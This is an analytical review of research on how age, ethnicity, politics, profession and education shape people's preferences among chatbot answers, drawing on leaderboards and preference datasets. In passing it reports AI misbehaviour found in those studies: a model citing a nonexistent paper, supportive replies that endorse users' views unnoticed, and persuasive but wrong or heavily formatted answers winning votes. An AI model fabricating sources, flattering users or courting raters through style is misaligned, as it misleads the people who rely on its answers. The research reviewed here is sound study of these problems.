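These differences look modest compared with the differences between models. In July 2026, GPT-5.2 Chat ranked 11th, while o3 and GPT-5, from the same company, ranked 40th and 42nd. Bhatia attributes the gap to how OpenAI tuned the models, since it built o3 and GPT-5 mainly for reasoning and technical work. A model's rank can also depend more on which quality people are judging than on their age. Terra ranked 14th for task performance and 29th for communication style, though the same participants judged both.

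### How much of the rank shift is luck?

Models would change places between groups by chance even if every group had the same tastes. Petrova and colleagues do not report how large the average shift would be in that case, so we cannot compare the 2.8 places with it. If a group's order were unrelated to the overall order, the 28 models would shift by an average of 9.3 places.

The estimate of 1.2 points per place gives a rough baseline for how much rankings would shift by chance. BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users* lists between 1,400 and 2,300 comparisons for each model across all groups. With 1,800 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.1 points, or one place. Within a single group, each model had about 160 comparisons, which raises the standard error to nearly 4 points, or three places. Rankings for separate groups would therefore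 shift by an average of two or three places by chance alone, about the same as the shift for age in HUMAINE.

But HUMAINE does not rank models separately for each group, and its partial pooling should remove much of this noise. Comparing age with ethnicity and politics also gives a rough check. Prolific recruited the ethnic and political groups in similar numbers to the age groups, so rankings should vary by chance about as much across all three. The shifts for ethnicity and politics were only about half as large as those for age, which suggests that chance doesn't explain the whole age effect.

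Pooling does exaggerate this contrast somewhat, because it removes less of the luck from the age adjustments than from the ethnic and political ones.

Among older participants, Magistral did worse and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in both the US and the UK. This agreement is harder to explain away because different people took part in each country. But Petrova and colleagues chose these examples from 28 models after seeing the results, and striking examples chosen that way tend to look weaker when someone repeats the study.

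To get a better baseline, one could repeatedly shuffle the participants' ages, as in the test described earlier, and record the average rank shift each time. If the shuffled data almost never produced a shift of 2.8 places or more, the observed shift would be unlikely to be due to chance. Prolific has released the votes with each participant's age, so anyone could run this test.

By June 2026, Prolific was grouping the models on its leaderboard into statistical tiers so that readers would not take exact ranks too literally. Bhatia says that about 1,100 comparisons are enough to place a new model in a tier but not to fix its rank. By that standard, 160 comparisons within one age group are too few to establish whether a model is 5th or 10th.

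### Ethnicity and politics

It is not clear whether ethnicity or politics matters more. In its first release, Prolific described disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low. In the later paper, which added one model and about 2,600 comparisons, politics had the larger rank shift by 0.2 places. That gap is too small to support either order, and Prolific may have measured disagreement differently in the two accounts.

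Petrova's article in TechRadar puts more weight on the lack of political division, saying that people across the political spectrum in both countries largely agree about which models they prefer. This is useful to know about everyday use, which made up much of the data: people were seeking information in 71.5% of the conversations, and the most common subjects were health, sport, technology, cooking and the creative arts. Petrova and colleagues don't report how many conversations were political, because politics was not on the list of subjects they gave the program that sorted them.

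HUMAINE's votes mostly concern everyday tasks such as planning dinners. A Republican and a Democrat can agree about which model does this better and still disagree about which gives a fairer answer on gun control. HUMAINE also hid the models' names, so participants could not vote against a model because they disliked its maker's politics. People who know which company made each model might divide more sharply by party.

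Ethnic groups could have similar tastes in travel advice and still differ over whether an answer is offensive or harmful. When people rated chatbot conversations for safety, Homan and colleagues found that the effect of a rater's race depended strongly on the rater's gender.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, see more disagreement in HUMAINE than Prolific does. They reanalysed a later release of the votes by ethnicity and politics, but not by age. They looked for pairs of models where most of one group chose model A and most of another chose model B, and they describe the differences between groups as substantial.

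Reversals are a poor measure of how much groups disagree. A group split 51 to 49 and another split 49 to 51 count as a reversal, although their preferences are almost identical. Small groups can also produce reversals by chance. Khalaf and colleagues compared 15 models, which form 105 pairs, and their smallest ethnic group had 1,392 votes, or about 13 per pair. If that group's true preference was 55% to 45% for model A over model B, a majority of 13 independent votes would still go to B 36% of the time. The political groups were Democrats, Republicans, independents and Labour supporters, so a reversal between Labour supporters and another group might reflect country rather than politics.

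A different test in the same paper gives better evidence of ethnic differences. Khalaf and colleagues compared *lotteries*, rules that pick a model at random with set probabilities, such as 60% for A and 40% for B. They chose one lottery to suit participants as a whole, and chose "robust" lotteries to give more protection to whichever group would otherwise do worst. They chose each lottery using 80% of the votes and tested it on the other 20%. The robust lotteries improved results for the worst-served ethnic groups and modestly worsened them for the best-served ones.

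The improvement is some evidence that ethnic groups prefer different models, because a preference that appeared in the first set of votes only by luck would not usually reappear in the second. However, spreading the choice over several models also reduces the damage when one of them did well in the first set by luck. Khalaf and colleagues report this as a benefit of their method, and it could have helped the worst-served groups even if their tastes were the same as everyone else's.

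### Who calls a tie, and on what

Petrova and colleagues found that ties for overall winner increased with age, from 9.7% to 12.5%, which they describe as a 29% rise in indecisiveness. That is correct as a relative increase, but it amounts to fewer than three extra ties in every 100 comparisons.

Ties on task performance rose from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% at all ages. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. Older people might instead be asking for things that both models do well, or be less inclined to mark down an answer that is good enough. Older people seem to notice differences in style about as readily as younger people do.

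Petrova and colleagues also tested whether combinations of attributes affect ties. In the US, tie rates varied little between groups, and combinations of age and ethnicity accounted for 41% of that variation. The largest difference between a combination's tie rate and the rate predicted from age and ethnicity separately was 2.0 percentage points. With 500 comparisons, a typical number for a combination, the standard error of an 11% tie rate is 1.4 points. Chance could easily produce one difference of 2 points among the 12 combinations.

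The largest departure in the UK was 8.5 points, for a combination of politics and ethnicity, but some of those combinations had very few comparisons. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, made only 26, which gives a standard error of about 6 points. The test also covers only how often people call a tie, not whether, say, older Asian participants prefer different models from those their age and ethnicity would separately predict.

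On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of judgements were ties. The roughly 8,400 judgements with a winner, spread over 28 models and 22 groups, are too few to show whether particular groups trust different models. Ties may have been common because the models were equally trustworthy, or because nothing in the conversations tested their trustworthiness. Petrova favours the second explanation in TechRadar, arguing that ordinary conversations rarely test a model's ethics.

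Trust scores are also easy to misread. In December 2025, VentureBeat reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 69% on trust, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are the probability that each model ranks first on trust, not the share of people who trust it. A model can be very likely to rank first even if it beats its nearest rival only slightly more than half the time.

### Does the age pattern hold for newer models?

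The models in the original study date from 2025 or earlier, and Prolific has since tested many newer ones. According to VentureBeat, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on three of the four qualities, but a DeepSeek model beat it on communication style. Gemini 3 Pro also did consistently well across all 22 groups. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the ranking still changed slightly with the audience and that he thought age made the most difference.

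By July 2026, three Google models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were well ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 models. Bhatia reported early signs of an age difference in the results for Terra. Every US group ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8, and three also seemed to prefer it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, most strongly people aged 18 to 34. Bhatia warns that these first-day results have wide margins of error.

Both updates are consistent with the original finding, but neither gives a new average rank shift for age, so they don't show whether the effect has grown or shrunk. They also don't show whether older people still tend to prefer Google's models. Both updates come from Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that demographics matter, so an outside analysis of the age data would be stronger evidence.

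Some of the difference between age groups may also come from experience with chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 61% of US adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. For Gemini, the figures were 30% and 11%. Younger participants are therefore more likely to be used to a particular style of answer, and may prefer models that resemble the chatbot they already use. HUMAINE's formula has no term for this experience, so its age effect includes any effect of experience, along with any effect of what people ask about.

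If experience with chatbots explains the age gap, people over 55 who use them every day should already vote much like younger people, and the gap should narrow as more older people take up chatbots. If older people want something different from an answer, the gap should remain among regular users. Asking participants how often they use chatbots, and comparing age groups with similar habits, would help to separate the two explanations.

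## Do profession and education change which answer people prefer?

Profession is linked to which models people vote for, but the average effect is small, changing the chance that one model beats another by about 2 percentage points. Larger differences appear when people with specialist training judge work in their own field, partly because they notice faults that others miss. Researchers have hardly tested education on its own, although several services record it.

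### Votes in the middle of ordinary chats

Most of the evidence on profession comes from SEAL Showdown. Scale AI gives its contributors free access to a chat application with models from many companies, which they can use for work or anything else. The application occasionally offers users a comparison of two answers to the message they have just sent, which they can decline before seeing either answer. One answer comes from the model they were already using and the other from a rival model, with neither model named. Users who accept choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", and then learn the models' names. The chat continues from the winning answer, and the application suggests switching to the model that produced it.

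These votes are about problems people brought to a chatbot themselves, so they are more realistic than votes from a paid task with a minimum number of messages. But people choose which model they chat with, so one side of each comparison depends on their existing habits. A regular user may also recognise a familiar model's style without seeing its name. Scale AI gives priority to pairs with few votes and adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model for the answer from the model the person was already using.

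Model rankings depend heavily on style control, which adjusts for an answer's length, formatting and loading time. An answer that is 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than the other wins 20% of the time, while one that is 2,000 tokens longer wins 67%. Users also tend to prefer answers with more formatting and answers that take longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may read a delay as a sign of careful thought. In September 2025, style control moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and put GPT-5 Chat on top.

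The style controls assume that everyone values length and formatting equally. If lawyers like long answers more than engineers do, wordy models will score higher among lawyers even after style control. Part of any difference between professions could therefore reflect taste for length or formatting.

### What lawyers, clinicians and engineers ask

In January 2026, Gu and colleagues at Scale analysed 583,043 opening requests from ordinary chats and 108,176 requests that led to votes. They took each user's most recent job title from a résumé and had a language model sort it into one of 12 professions.

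Problem solving accounted for 71% of software engineers' requests, compared with 58% for people in data, IT and cybersecurity and 52% for other engineers and scientists. Legal and policy professionals used chatbots more for writing. Drafting, editing and similar work made up 32% of their requests, and questions seeking information made up 29%.

Professionals also asked harder questions in their own fields. A language model rated 61.2% of medical professionals' health questions and 50.7% of legal professionals' legal questions as highly difficult, meaning they would take an advanced degree to answer. The gap between professionals and other users was smaller in technology. Some of these ratings may reflect vocabulary, since a nurse and a patient can ask about the same symptom in different words.

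Even on specialist subjects, most questions came from people outside the profession. The table shows the share of questions in each field that came from professionals in that field.

| Field | All requests in the field | A subject professionals favour | A subject other users favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 11% | 24% (treating severe psychiatric disorders) | 3% (sleep and fatigue) |
| Technology | 30% | 50% (large-scale server infrastructure) | 19% (building AI models) |
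| Law | 4% | 17% (court pleadings and motions) | 2% (visas and citizenship) |

If votes follow the same pattern as other requests, a ranking for medical questions would mostly reflect the votes of people who are not clinicians. Someone choosing a model for a hospital would need a ranking based on clinicians' votes.

### How large is the profession effect?

Gu and colleagues found that adding profession to the statistical model explained the votes better than style control alone. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 392.62 for 209 extra terms, and it fell to 304.65 when they also controlled for the topic of each request. Both results have a p-value below 0.001.

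Those p-values indicate that some effect probably exists. Gu and colleagues do not report its size, so the next table gives rough estimates calculated from the published statistics. These estimates assume that the test used all 108,176 votes and that most win rates were fairly close to 50%.

| | Profession alone | After controlling for topic |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio statistic | 392.62 | 304.65 |
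| Amount above the 209 expected by chance | 184 | 96 |
| Improvement in fit per vote | 0.0018 nats | 0.0014 nats |
| Typical change in a win rate | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Change in the Akaike criterion | 25 worse | 113 worse |

A nat is a unit of log-likelihood. Predicting every vote by tossing a coin gives a loss of 0.69 nats per vote, and perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. Adding profession to the statistical model reduces the loss by about 0.002 nats per vote. This is equivalent to raising the probability the model typically gives the winning answer from, for example, 60% to about 60.1%.

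We can estimate the typical change in a win rate from how far the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds the value expected by chance, which is 184 here. When two models are evenly matched, shifting the win rate by *d* improves the log-likelihood by about 2*d*² per vote. The statistic is twice the total improvement, so the excess over *N* votes is about 4*Nd*². Setting this equal to 184 gives *d* = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. If the test used only half the votes, the same statistic would imply a change of 2.9 points.

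The Akaike criterion estimates whether extra terms will help predict new votes. It applies a penalty of 2 for each term, which comes to 418 for the 209 profession terms. Adding profession improves the fit by only 392.62, so the version without profession scores better. This is compatible with a tiny p-value, because the effect can be real even if the 209 separate estimates of it are too noisy to be useful. Partial pooling would handle the noise better. On these figures, it would shrink the raw profession effects by about half, or by about two-thirds after controlling for topic.

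Controlling for topic reduces the statistic by 22% and its excess over chance by nearly half. Much of the apparent difference between professions therefore seems to come from the topics their members ask about.

Repeated votes by the same people could account for some of the rest, because a Showdown user who stays with one model will judge it repeatedly. With 209 extra terms, the statistic has to exceed about 244 to be significant at the 5% level. If repeated voting inflated it by 25%, the result after controlling for topic would no longer be significant. If people typically judged the same model five times, a correlation of only about 0.06 between each person's votes would cause that much inflation. The result without controlling for topic would remain significant unless the correlation reached about 0.15. Scale AI says most users take part in only a handful of comparisons, which limits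 the problem, but Gu and colleagues don't mention correcting for it.

Some groups could still differ by more than the 2-point average. If the whole effect came from one profession that cast a tenth of the votes, that profession's win rates would differ from everyone else's by about 6.5 points. Lawyers or surgeons could have quite distinctive preferences and barely affect a test that covers everybody.

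### Engineers' votes on code

Gu and colleagues closely examined the votes of only one profession, software engineering. They took 32,535 votes on coding tasks and ranked the models separately for software engineers and for everyone else. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored noticeably higher among the engineers, with and without extended thinking (extra reasoning before the answer).

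Engineers may be better at telling which code will work, or they may care more about how easy it is to maintain. They may also ask for different kinds of code. Half of the requests about server infrastructure came from technology professionals, compared with 22% of requests about spreadsheets and similar tools. Comparing only coding requests does not remove this difference.

The agreement across four versions makes a chance result less likely, but the four are two models from one company, each run in two ways. Their version names are dated 29 September and 1 October 2025, and the analysis stopped at the end of November, so their scores are based on about two months of votes. Gu and colleagues describe the increase as huge but give no figures or margins of error for it in their text. They also chose this example after comparing many models.

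The difference may look smaller than it is because the non-engineers include people who work in data, IT and cybersecurity, many of whom write code for a living. Comparing software engineers with people who seldom program might reveal a wider gap.

### Experts and other people judging the same answers

In Showdown, people in different professions vote on different questions, so their votes can't show whether an engineer and a teacher would disagree about the same piece of code. Testing that would require both to judge the same answers.

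In MultiPref, the dataset that *Whose Gold?* reanalyses, two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), an expert is someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The two experts agreed with each other, and so did the two crowd workers, on 2,885 pairs. The groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs, and in another 14.4% only one group called a tie.

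Experts often disagree with each other too. Across the full dataset, the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. *Whose Gold?* also examines MT-Bench, where both the benchmark's creators and recruited experts judged the same answers. The two groups chose opposite winners in 8.5% of comparable cases. The 9% reversal rate between experts and crowd workers in MultiPref is therefore not clear evidence that expertise changes preferences, because two groups of well-qualified judges can differ about as much.

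Replacing the crowd's votes with the experts' changed the six models' win rates by up to 2.1 points in one direction and 2.8 in the other. The standard deviation of these changes was 1.9 points, close to the 2.1 points calculated for professions on Showdown, although the two studies used different judges, models and questions. A difference of about 2 points therefore seems a reasonable estimate for general requests.

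The gap was much larger for creative writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked professionally trained writers and AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The judges were 28 writers who had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the main US degree in creative writing, and 516 general readers with a college education. They compared one human passage with one AI passage at a time, without being told which was which, and chose the better one.

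The models first worked from instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of individual authors. The table gives the share of comparisons that the AI passage won.

| Judges | Question | AI given instructions and examples | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Better writing | 57% | 70% |
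| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which can sound more lopsided than these percentages. For trained writers judging quality, they report 0.13, which is the odds that the AI passage wins divided by the odds that the human passage wins. This ratio is the square of the ordinary odds that the AI passage wins, so 0.13 corresponds to the AI passage winning about 27% of the time.

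In the first round, general readers and trained writers had opposite preferences, with a gap of about 30 percentage points on writing quality. Carelessness among the general readers can't explain this, because random choices would have pulled their figure towards 50%, and it was clearly higher. However, they agreed with one another very little. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, general readers scored 0.08 on quality and trained writers scored 0.41.

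The trained writers marked passages down for features typical of AI prose, and clichés were an important factor. These features bothered general readers much less. After fine-tuning removed most of them, the writers preferred the AI passages too, and the gap on quality fell to about 12 points. The writers' earlier votes therefore seem to have been a reaction to these features rather than to AI writing in general.

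The expert judges wrote the human passages, although nobody judged their own work. They may have favoured writing that resembled what they were trained to produce. The study also compared AI with people, and passages from two chatbots usually differ from each other much less than an early AI passage differs from a professional writer's.

In one study, experts liked AI writing more than other people did. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) compared survey questions generated by a language model with questions the model had pretested. Thirteen experts clearly preferred the generated questions, while 238 ordinary participants were fairly evenly split. This is weak evidence because there were so few experts and only three questions, but the result is the opposite of that in the first round of the writing study.

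### Taste, or a better eye for mistakes?

An expert and a beginner can vote differently because they want different things. They can also vote differently when they want the same thing, such as a correct answer, but only the expert can tell which answer is correct. In that case, the beginner would probably change their vote if someone pointed out the mistake.

The writers' dislike of clichés is mostly a matter of taste. A cliché is not a factual error, and a reader can enjoy one without misunderstanding the passage. But whether a cited source supports a claim is a factual question.

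Researchers seem to check whether an answer's citations support it. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena where two models answer questions about scientific literature, with citations. The arena had collected 20,832 votes by January 2026. The voters in its first phase were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. They favoured answers whose citations supported the text and marked down answers whose citations were irrelevant or contradicted it.

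Zhao and colleagues compare this with Search Arena, a site where the general public votes on models that search the web. The figures below measure how strongly each feature was associated with winning. A positive number means that answers with more of the feature tended to win more often.

| Feature of the answer | Researchers on SciArena | Public on Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.04 | 0.21 |
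| Citations that support the text | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant citations | -0.15 | 0.27 |
| Length | 0.14 | 0.33 |

On Search Arena an irrelevant citation helped an answer about as much as a relevant one. It is hard to believe that people wanted irrelevant sources. More likely they took a citation as a sign of reliability and didn't check it, or couldn't. (The SciArena figure for irrelevant citations also includes those that contradict the text.)

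But the two sites differ in more than their voters. SciArena gives both models the same retrieved passages and strips out most formatting, and its first voters had an hour of training. People asking about their own research also have more reason to check a source than people looking up a film. Showing the same answers to researchers and the public would show whether the difference in preferences comes from who the voters are or from these other differences.

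In SciArena, researchers in similar fields usually agreed. Two experts who judged the same pair of answers gave the same verdict 82% of the time, and researchers who judged a pair again at least two weeks later repeated their original verdict 94% of the time. SciArena's experts agreed with one another far more often than MultiPref's did, probably in part because SciArena chose second judges whose research was close to the first judge's. Its questions may also have had clearer answers.

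Doctors' comments clearly show that some of them spotted errors in the answers. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians who put their own medical questions to pairs of models. The site checks US users' credentials through a medical network or a national register. One voter recognised a sign of Alzheimer's disease in an image of brain tissue and rejected an answer describing a structure that wasn't there. Few people without medical training could have caught that mistake. Another voter noticed that a model had apparently cited a paper that did not exist.

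Yet when clinicians explained their votes in writing, they cited depth and detail more often than accuracy (about a third of the 153 explained votes, compared with about a fifth). This doesn't mean that clinicians care more about detail than about being right, because they can't use accuracy to choose between two correct answers, and those who explain their votes may not be typical of those who don't.

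Clinicians also responded to presentation, choosing answers with more bold text more often even after Wu and colleagues accounted for which model wrote them. The researchers warn that a persuasive but wrong answer could win a doctor's vote. MedArena had no lay voters, so it cannot show how far clinicians' preferences differ from patients'.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what untrained people miss, using replies that offer emotional support. A model answered posts from people who were upset or wanted advice, and was told to reply as a friend, as a therapist, or with no particular role. Two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public then looked for specific behaviour in the replies, including endorsement, such as agreeing with the poster's account of who was to blame.

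Most lay raters spotted the endorsement in 18 of the 30 instances (60%) that both trained raters had marked, compared with 86% for comfort and reassurance. In a larger set of replies, the friend versions contained more endorsement than the therapist versions, but the public rated the two about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. People can apparently find a reply helpful without noticing the endorsement in it.

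The two trained raters agreed only moderately on how strong the endorsement was, and with 30 instances the margin of error is wide, from 42% to 75%. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since some people really have been treated badly. Chi and colleagues did not ask the trained raters which replies they preferred, so the study shows a difference in what people notice, but not whether it leads to different votes.

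*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a similar gap. In 48% of the conversations where experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it showed understanding or validated the other person's feelings. No two experts disagreed in that way. Because a single dissenting crowd worker was enough for a conversation to count, the 48% overstates how often the crowd as a whole would misjudge such a reply.

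Greater expertise can also make people more willing to accept that two answers are both defensible. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers reviewed cases where an AI judge disagreed with their assessment of an answer. They often switched to the AI's view when the subject was close to their field, but when it was within their speciality, they switched less and more often called the difference subjective. Some disagreement therefore remains even among people who are good at spotting mistakes.

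Researchers could separate taste from error-spotting by asking experts and non-experts to vote on the same answers, then pointing out any factual errors and asking everyone to vote again. If the two groups' votes became more alike, the original gap came mainly from missed errors. Any remaining gap would be closer to a difference in taste.

### Does education matter by itself?

Several projects have recorded users' education but have not published a ranking by education level. Scale AI gives only the share of Showdown users at each level. Petrova and colleagues left education out of HUMAINE's statistical model.

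Prolific's earlier study of 514 Americans came closer to answering this question. Prolific grouped people by education into "college" and "no college", then used this and the other attributes it had recorded to estimate how the US population would rate six models. This method produces a separate estimate for each education group. At the launch, Prolific said it had broken down all its evaluations by demographic attributes, but its account of the method gives no result for education.

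With about 514 ratings per model, split evenly between people with and without a college education, the study could reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it would probably have missed anything smaller.

Studies of experts give some indirect evidence. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that MultiPref's organisers asked about degrees to decide who counted as an expert. MultiPref's comparison of experts with crowd workers is therefore partly a comparison by education, and win rates differed by only about 2 points between the two groups. In the writing study, all the general readers had been to college but preferred the AI passages that trained writers rejected, so a college education alone did not give them the writers' preferences.

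*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) used people's own education to study how they labelled contentious text. In two datasets, one of them about offensive language, language models agreed less with college-educated people than with others. In a third, education made no significant difference. These results are limited evidence about votes on chatbots, because people who disagree about whether a comment is offensive may still prefer the same answer to a question about tax.

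Education may matter most when someone wants an explanation. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) studied this with 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. They asked GPT-4 to answer each question for three kinds of adult, whose education had ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school.

In the first experiment, participants acted as teachers. They read GPT-4's explanations for 400 of the questions and judged which level of schooling each one suited. The majority judgment matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For 40 questions, the researchers had also collected explanations from websites by hand, and the majority judgment matched the intended level for 79% of those.

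People judged most of GPT-4's explanations to be at high-school level, whatever the intended audience. Its answers did grow from an average of 4.6 sentences for elementary school to 8.5 for graduate school, and they used more uncommon words. But standard readability scores for the three versions overlapped heavily, mostly between high-school and college level.

In the second experiment, Joshi and colleagues recruited adults based on their own education, including graduates in physics and psychology. Each person read an explanation and said whether it introduced a new idea and, if so, whether the idea connected with something they knew. If nothing was new, they got a more advanced version, and if the new idea made no sense to them, they got a simpler one. An explanation counted as informative only if the reader answered yes to both questions.

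GPT-4's explanations worked less well for people with more education. Physics graduates found a GPT-4 explanation that was both informative and written for their level on only 19% of questions. Explanations collected by hand were informative about 20% more often than GPT-4's in relative terms, averaged over all groups.

The experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a chatbot would do today. The finding that people with different schooling get different things from the same explanation is less likely to be outdated. But participants never chose between two explanations, and someone who learned nothing new from a simple answer might still have preferred it for being short and clear.

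A person's highest level of education is also only a rough guide to what they know about any one subject. The questions covered science, law, history and culture, and a physics graduate may know no more than anyone else about why countries have flags. An explanation of flags written for high-school students could suit that graduate well, yet the 19% figure would count it as a mismatch. A person's knowledge of the subject is probably more useful than their highest degree for choosing how to explain something, but a typical sign-up form doesn't ask about it.

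## Does it matter whose votes choose the model?

Developers usually serve the same model to everybody, no matter whose votes they used to choose or train it. Even if groups' preferences differ by only a few percentage points, people who never voted could end up with a model they like less.

### How PRISM collected its ratings

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). At least 300 lived in the US and at least 300 in the UK, and these two samples roughly matched each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity.

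Participants first filled in a survey about their background and their use of chatbots. They also described their own values, wrote instructions for an ideal chatbot and rated how important different qualities were. Most agreed that answers should be factual, well written and helpful, with average ratings between 87 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

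Most participants then had conversations with language models, 8,011 in total across 21 models. The researchers asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, each told to use at most 50 words. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

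Unlike a vote, a rating shows how much someone prefers an answer, but people use a slider in very different ways. Three participants wrote "Hello", got the same polite greeting back, and rated it 1, 24 and 100. To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues therefore turned the ratings into pairwise wins and counted close scores as ties.

### Different topics and different rankings

The first of PRISM's three analyses tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted which topics people raised. A program sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics. After the researchers controlled for the type of conversation, 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

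These differences were modest, and people from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. For example, one cluster of messages asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Differences in topic can still distort comparisons between groups, and this problem also affects PRISM's other two analyses.

The second analysis ranked the models separately for different groups, using 6,669 opening messages from 1,246 people. A model's score is the share of time an imaginary visitor would spend there while moving from model to model. At each step, the visitor picks a rival at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of comparisons the rival won.

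Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the US than it did overall. A small version of Meta's Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. All 21 models are now obsolete, so the rankings are useful only as evidence of how much the choice of voters can change a result.

Some of that movement was probably luck. At least 600 participants were in the US and UK, which left at most 900 for all other regions together. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, almost any of the top ten models could rank well. The seven-place moves are also among the largest across 21 models and several regions. If a region's ranking were unrelated to the overall one, models would move seven places on average.

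The models' ranking also changed with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, where people asked more about programming and other practical tasks. Refusing to answer lowered a model's score by about 9 points out of 100, so a cautious model would lose the most points when people ask about subjects like abortion or war.

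### A panel that chooses for everybody

In the third analysis, Kirk and colleagues used the ratings they had already collected to simulate what happens when a few people pick the model that everybody has to use.

The researchers drew a panel at random from the US sample and gave the panel's highest-rated model to everybody. Some panels contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole sample, while others contained 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. They then measured how well the chosen model suited the whole US sample, people who were not men, people who were not white and people under 45. They repeated the draw many times because two panels of the same kind can choose different models.

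They measured "welfare", meaning how well the chosen model suits people, by the average rating people gave the model. They also measured how often people rated it highest when it was among the models that answered their opening message. This second measure depends less on how people use the slider, and it gave similar results.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. A panel of 100 men served the US sample worse than a mixed panel of 100. Panels drawn from a single group tended to leave people outside that group worse off. The UK sample showed a similar pattern.

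Compared with mixed panels of the same size, all-white panels raised average welfare in the US sample but lowered it for people who were not white. Both can happen because most of the sample is white, so white people's ratings dominate the average, and an all-white panel identifies the majority's favourite more reliably than a mixed panel does.

In an invented example, 70% of users are white and a panel has to choose between models P and Q. White users would rate P at 70 and Q at 66, while other users would rate P at 60 and Q at 68. Across all users, P averages 67.0 and Q averages 66.6. A panel with the same racial mix as the users would therefore favor P by 0.4 points on average, while an all-white panel would favor it by 4. If chance typically shifts the gap by 5 points, the mixed panel picks P 53% of the time and the white panel 79% of the time.

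| Who is on the panel | How often it picks P | Average rating, all users | White users | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 53% | 66.8 | 68.1 | 63.7 |
| White only | 79% | 66.9 | 69.2 | 61.7 |

The white panel raises the overall average by 0.1 points but lowers the average for other users by 2 points. Someone who looked only at the overall average would conclude that the white panel had done a better job.

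PRISM's simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of being in the panel's group, because the researchers drew the panels from the same few hundred people whose welfare they then measured. Suppose white participants, by chance, had unusually good conversations with one model. White panels would tend to choose it, and white participants would appear well served, even if tastes in the wider population did not differ by ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are small, that some differences could be noise, and that groups might choose different models because they had different conversations.

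### The 45% result

No model satisfied a majority of the US sample by the second measure. People rated the most widely chosen model highest only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a single model to satisfy everyone.

The 45% figure is weak evidence for this, though it may still be true. Picking one of four models at random would give 25%. If everyone had the same tastes and one model beat each rival in 71% of direct comparisons, an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to four options predicts that people would choose it 45% of the time. They could choose another model the rest of the time because it happened to write a better answer on that occasion. To show that people want different models, we would need evidence that the same people, or the same groups, keep preferring the same alternatives.

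### Training on one group's feedback

Voters have limited influence when they can only choose among finished models. Training a model on their feedback could give them more, because it changes the model's answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this with 1,095 people in the US and Germany.

All participants judged answers from the same pool of 1,761, so differences in what people choose to ask could not affect the results. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotyping, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the requests were about gender. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), the researchers used a model without safety training and sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. As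 a result, many of the answers were much more offensive than anything an ordinary chatbot would write.

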